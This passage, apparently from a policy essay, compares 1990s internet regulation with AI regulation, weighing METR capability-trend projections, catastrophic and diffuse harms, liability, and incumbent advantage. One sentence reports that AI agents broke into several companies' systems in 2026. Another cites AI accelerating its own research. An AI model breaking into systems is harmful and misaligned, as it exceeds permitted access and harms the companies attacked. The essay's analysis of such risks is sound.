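| 3.6 months | 1,024 times | About 27,600 hours, or 14 years of full-time work |
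| 7 months | About 35 times | About 950 hours, or half a year of full-time work |
| 12 months | 8 times | 216 hours, or five weeks of full-time work |

The seven-month rate is the trend METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, and the 12-month rate is only an illustration. By comparison, the share of Americans online roughly tripled between 1995 and 1998. That figure measures adoption, not capability, but it gives some idea of the pace of change legislators faced.

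The top row is not a forecast. The same arithmetic over the ten years of the moratorium that the House passed in 2025 gives tasks that would take one person more than 100 million years, which shows how quickly such projections become meaningless. Progress could slow if computing power, money or suitable training problems ran short.

The measurements are also uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, an error that large changes the date a model reaches a given level by only about four months. The reanalysis could not test whether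 METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

A more serious problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work, since most have answers that a computer can check. The models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

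*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. Naam estimates that the trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best model on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, so that figure is about 12 minutes. If both grew at METR's rate, performance on real work would be about seven doublings, or 25 months, behind the benchmark. Naam thinks performance on real work is also improving much more slowly, but his evidence is OpenAI's data from June to October, a short period at one company. The 26.7 hours is his own conversion from a general index of AI capability, not a METR measurement.

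Progress might speed up instead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

Even the slower rates are fast compared with legislation. In the earlier example, a federal verification duty begins 21 months after Congress passes it. In that time, horizons would grow about 57-fold at METR's rate and eightfold at the older one. This is a good argument against a long ban on state rules with nothing in its place, and an equally good one against writing detailed tests into a statute. The Clinton administration made the latter argument about internet rules in 1997.

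### Slow harms and sudden ones

Social media's harms to teenagers built up over years, and each effect was usually small enough to be mistaken for something else. A company can still change its product in response, as Meta has agreed to do, but that comes too late for people already harmed.

Unlike the harms of the 1996 internet, an AI-assisted biological attack could kill many people before anyone knew that a model had helped, and no later design change would undo it. Waiting for clear evidence of harm before regulating works poorly when the first such evidence might be the attack itself.

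Lawsuits are also less useful against harms of this size. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September. A severe pandemic could cost many times that, so even one of the richest developers could not compensate all the victims. The threat of being sued therefore gives a company too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, even if courts handle ordinary injuries well. This supports requiring precautions in advance, at least for catastrophic risks.

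AI developers have also discussed these dangers in advance. In 1996, no message board had published a plan for testing whether it made teenagers depressed. Frontier safety frameworks name biological weapons and cyberattacks as risks, so Congress could not later claim that nobody had warned it. The companies are partly self-interested in giving these warnings, because describing a product as dangerous also advertises its power.

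Appel notes that a chatbot's developer can refuse a request before the user sees anything, while a social network usually removes a post after people have read it. A duty to prevent certain outputs is therefore more realistic for AI companies than a duty to read every user's post in advance is for message boards, though determined users can get around refusals.

Many AI harms will probably still be slow and diffuse. A teenager who relies on a chatbot for company may come to harm over months, much as one on Instagram might. Appel wrote in 2024 that AI companies earned money mainly from subscriptions, while social networks depended on advertising, which rewards them for holding people's attention. That difference is shrinking. By the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after it began, ChatGPT's advertising was earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion, though this was only about 2% of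 OpenAI's revenue. For slow, diffuse harms, the history of social media is a close precedent, and it supports the critics.

### If the forecasts are wrong

Predicted harms do not always occur. The FBI warned early on that encryption would hinder investigations, but wiretap figures for 2010 show that it rarely did. If Congress had banned strong encryption because of those warnings, online business would have been less secure for little apparent benefit. Supporters of regulatory restraint can fairly ask why predictions about AI deserve more trust.

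Some of the predicted events have begun on a small scale. In 2026, AI agents broke into several companies' systems. None of these break-ins was a catastrophe, and they are weak evidence about biological weapons. If no disaster happens, people will disagree about whether the forecasts were wrong or the precautions worked.

If the danger turns out to be small, a required test will have done less harm than a ban. The public will have borne the cost of the tests and some delay, provided that legislators are willing to repeal the requirement. Repeal could be difficult, because auditors and established companies may come to depend on a rule that nobody else needs.

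### Do early rules protect incumbents?

Rules often have fixed costs, which are easier for a large company to bear. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. That would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of revenue for a company that makes $50 million. A start-up with a budget of $660,000 could not pay it.

Thresholds can remove most of this problem. The FRONTIER Act, for example, exempts smaller developers from its framework and audit duties. For a company at the limit of $1 billion in AI spending over three years, $10 million would be about 3% of its yearly development spending. That is noticeable, but the cost of computing would be a far greater obstacle to competing with Anthropic.

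Rules that delay a release are more likely to help incumbents. An established developer can keep selling its current model while the government examines the next one, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. Incumbents also have more staff to advise an agency on its tests and may persuade it to adopt the methods they already use.

Open-weight developers have the most reason to worry about early rules. If a law required every developer to watch for misuse and withdraw models, as closed developers can, publishing weights would become almost impossible, and closed companies would lose some of their cheapest competition. Requiring a test before release would not have this effect, because anyone can test a model before publishing it. Critics who want early rules should therefore prefer duties that open-weight developers can meet, unless they want to ban the release of dangerous weights.

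### Similarities that remain

Companies still know more about their products than the public does. In November 2026, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a better reason for secrecy than Meta had for withholding its research on teenagers, but it leaves legislators with a similar problem. METR could still publish its main conclusions, whereas the public learned of Meta's research from a leak.

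CSIS describes an aviation system that might help. Airlines and manufacturers send safety reports to Mitre, a federally funded research organization, which circulates them anonymously to companies and regulators. A company can report a problem without giving the information directly to a competitor. Anonymity would be harder to preserve among a few AI developers, since readers might be able to tell whose model a report concerned.

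People also become dependent on new technology quickly. In 1996, Pew asked online users how much they would miss going online. Of those who had started in the last six months, 24% said "a lot", compared with 55% of those online for more than three years. Some of this gap exists because people who disliked the internet had already given it up. But when Pew re-interviewed people from 1995, only 21% of those who had said they would not miss it at all still felt that way.

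People may be coming to depend on AI even faster at work than at home. TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025) argues that companies sold the internet to households but are selling AI mainly to businesses. That exaggerated OpenAI's reliance on businesses, since it then earned most of its revenue from consumers, but by late 2026 businesses supplied about half. A hospital or bank that has reorganized its work around a model will probably join the developer in opposing any rule that might take the model away.

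AI developers have far more at stake than AOL did in 1996, so they will have strong reasons of their own to lobby. A company that has promised to spend $895 billion needs to keep releasing products people will pay for, and a law that delayed those products could leave it unable to meet its commitments.

Political agreement may not last either. CSIS cites a 2015 survey in which 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. At the time, few members of Congress saw much reason to regulate them. When opinion turned against them after the 2016 election, the parties wanted opposite changes to Section 230, and the companies had become rich enough to defend it.
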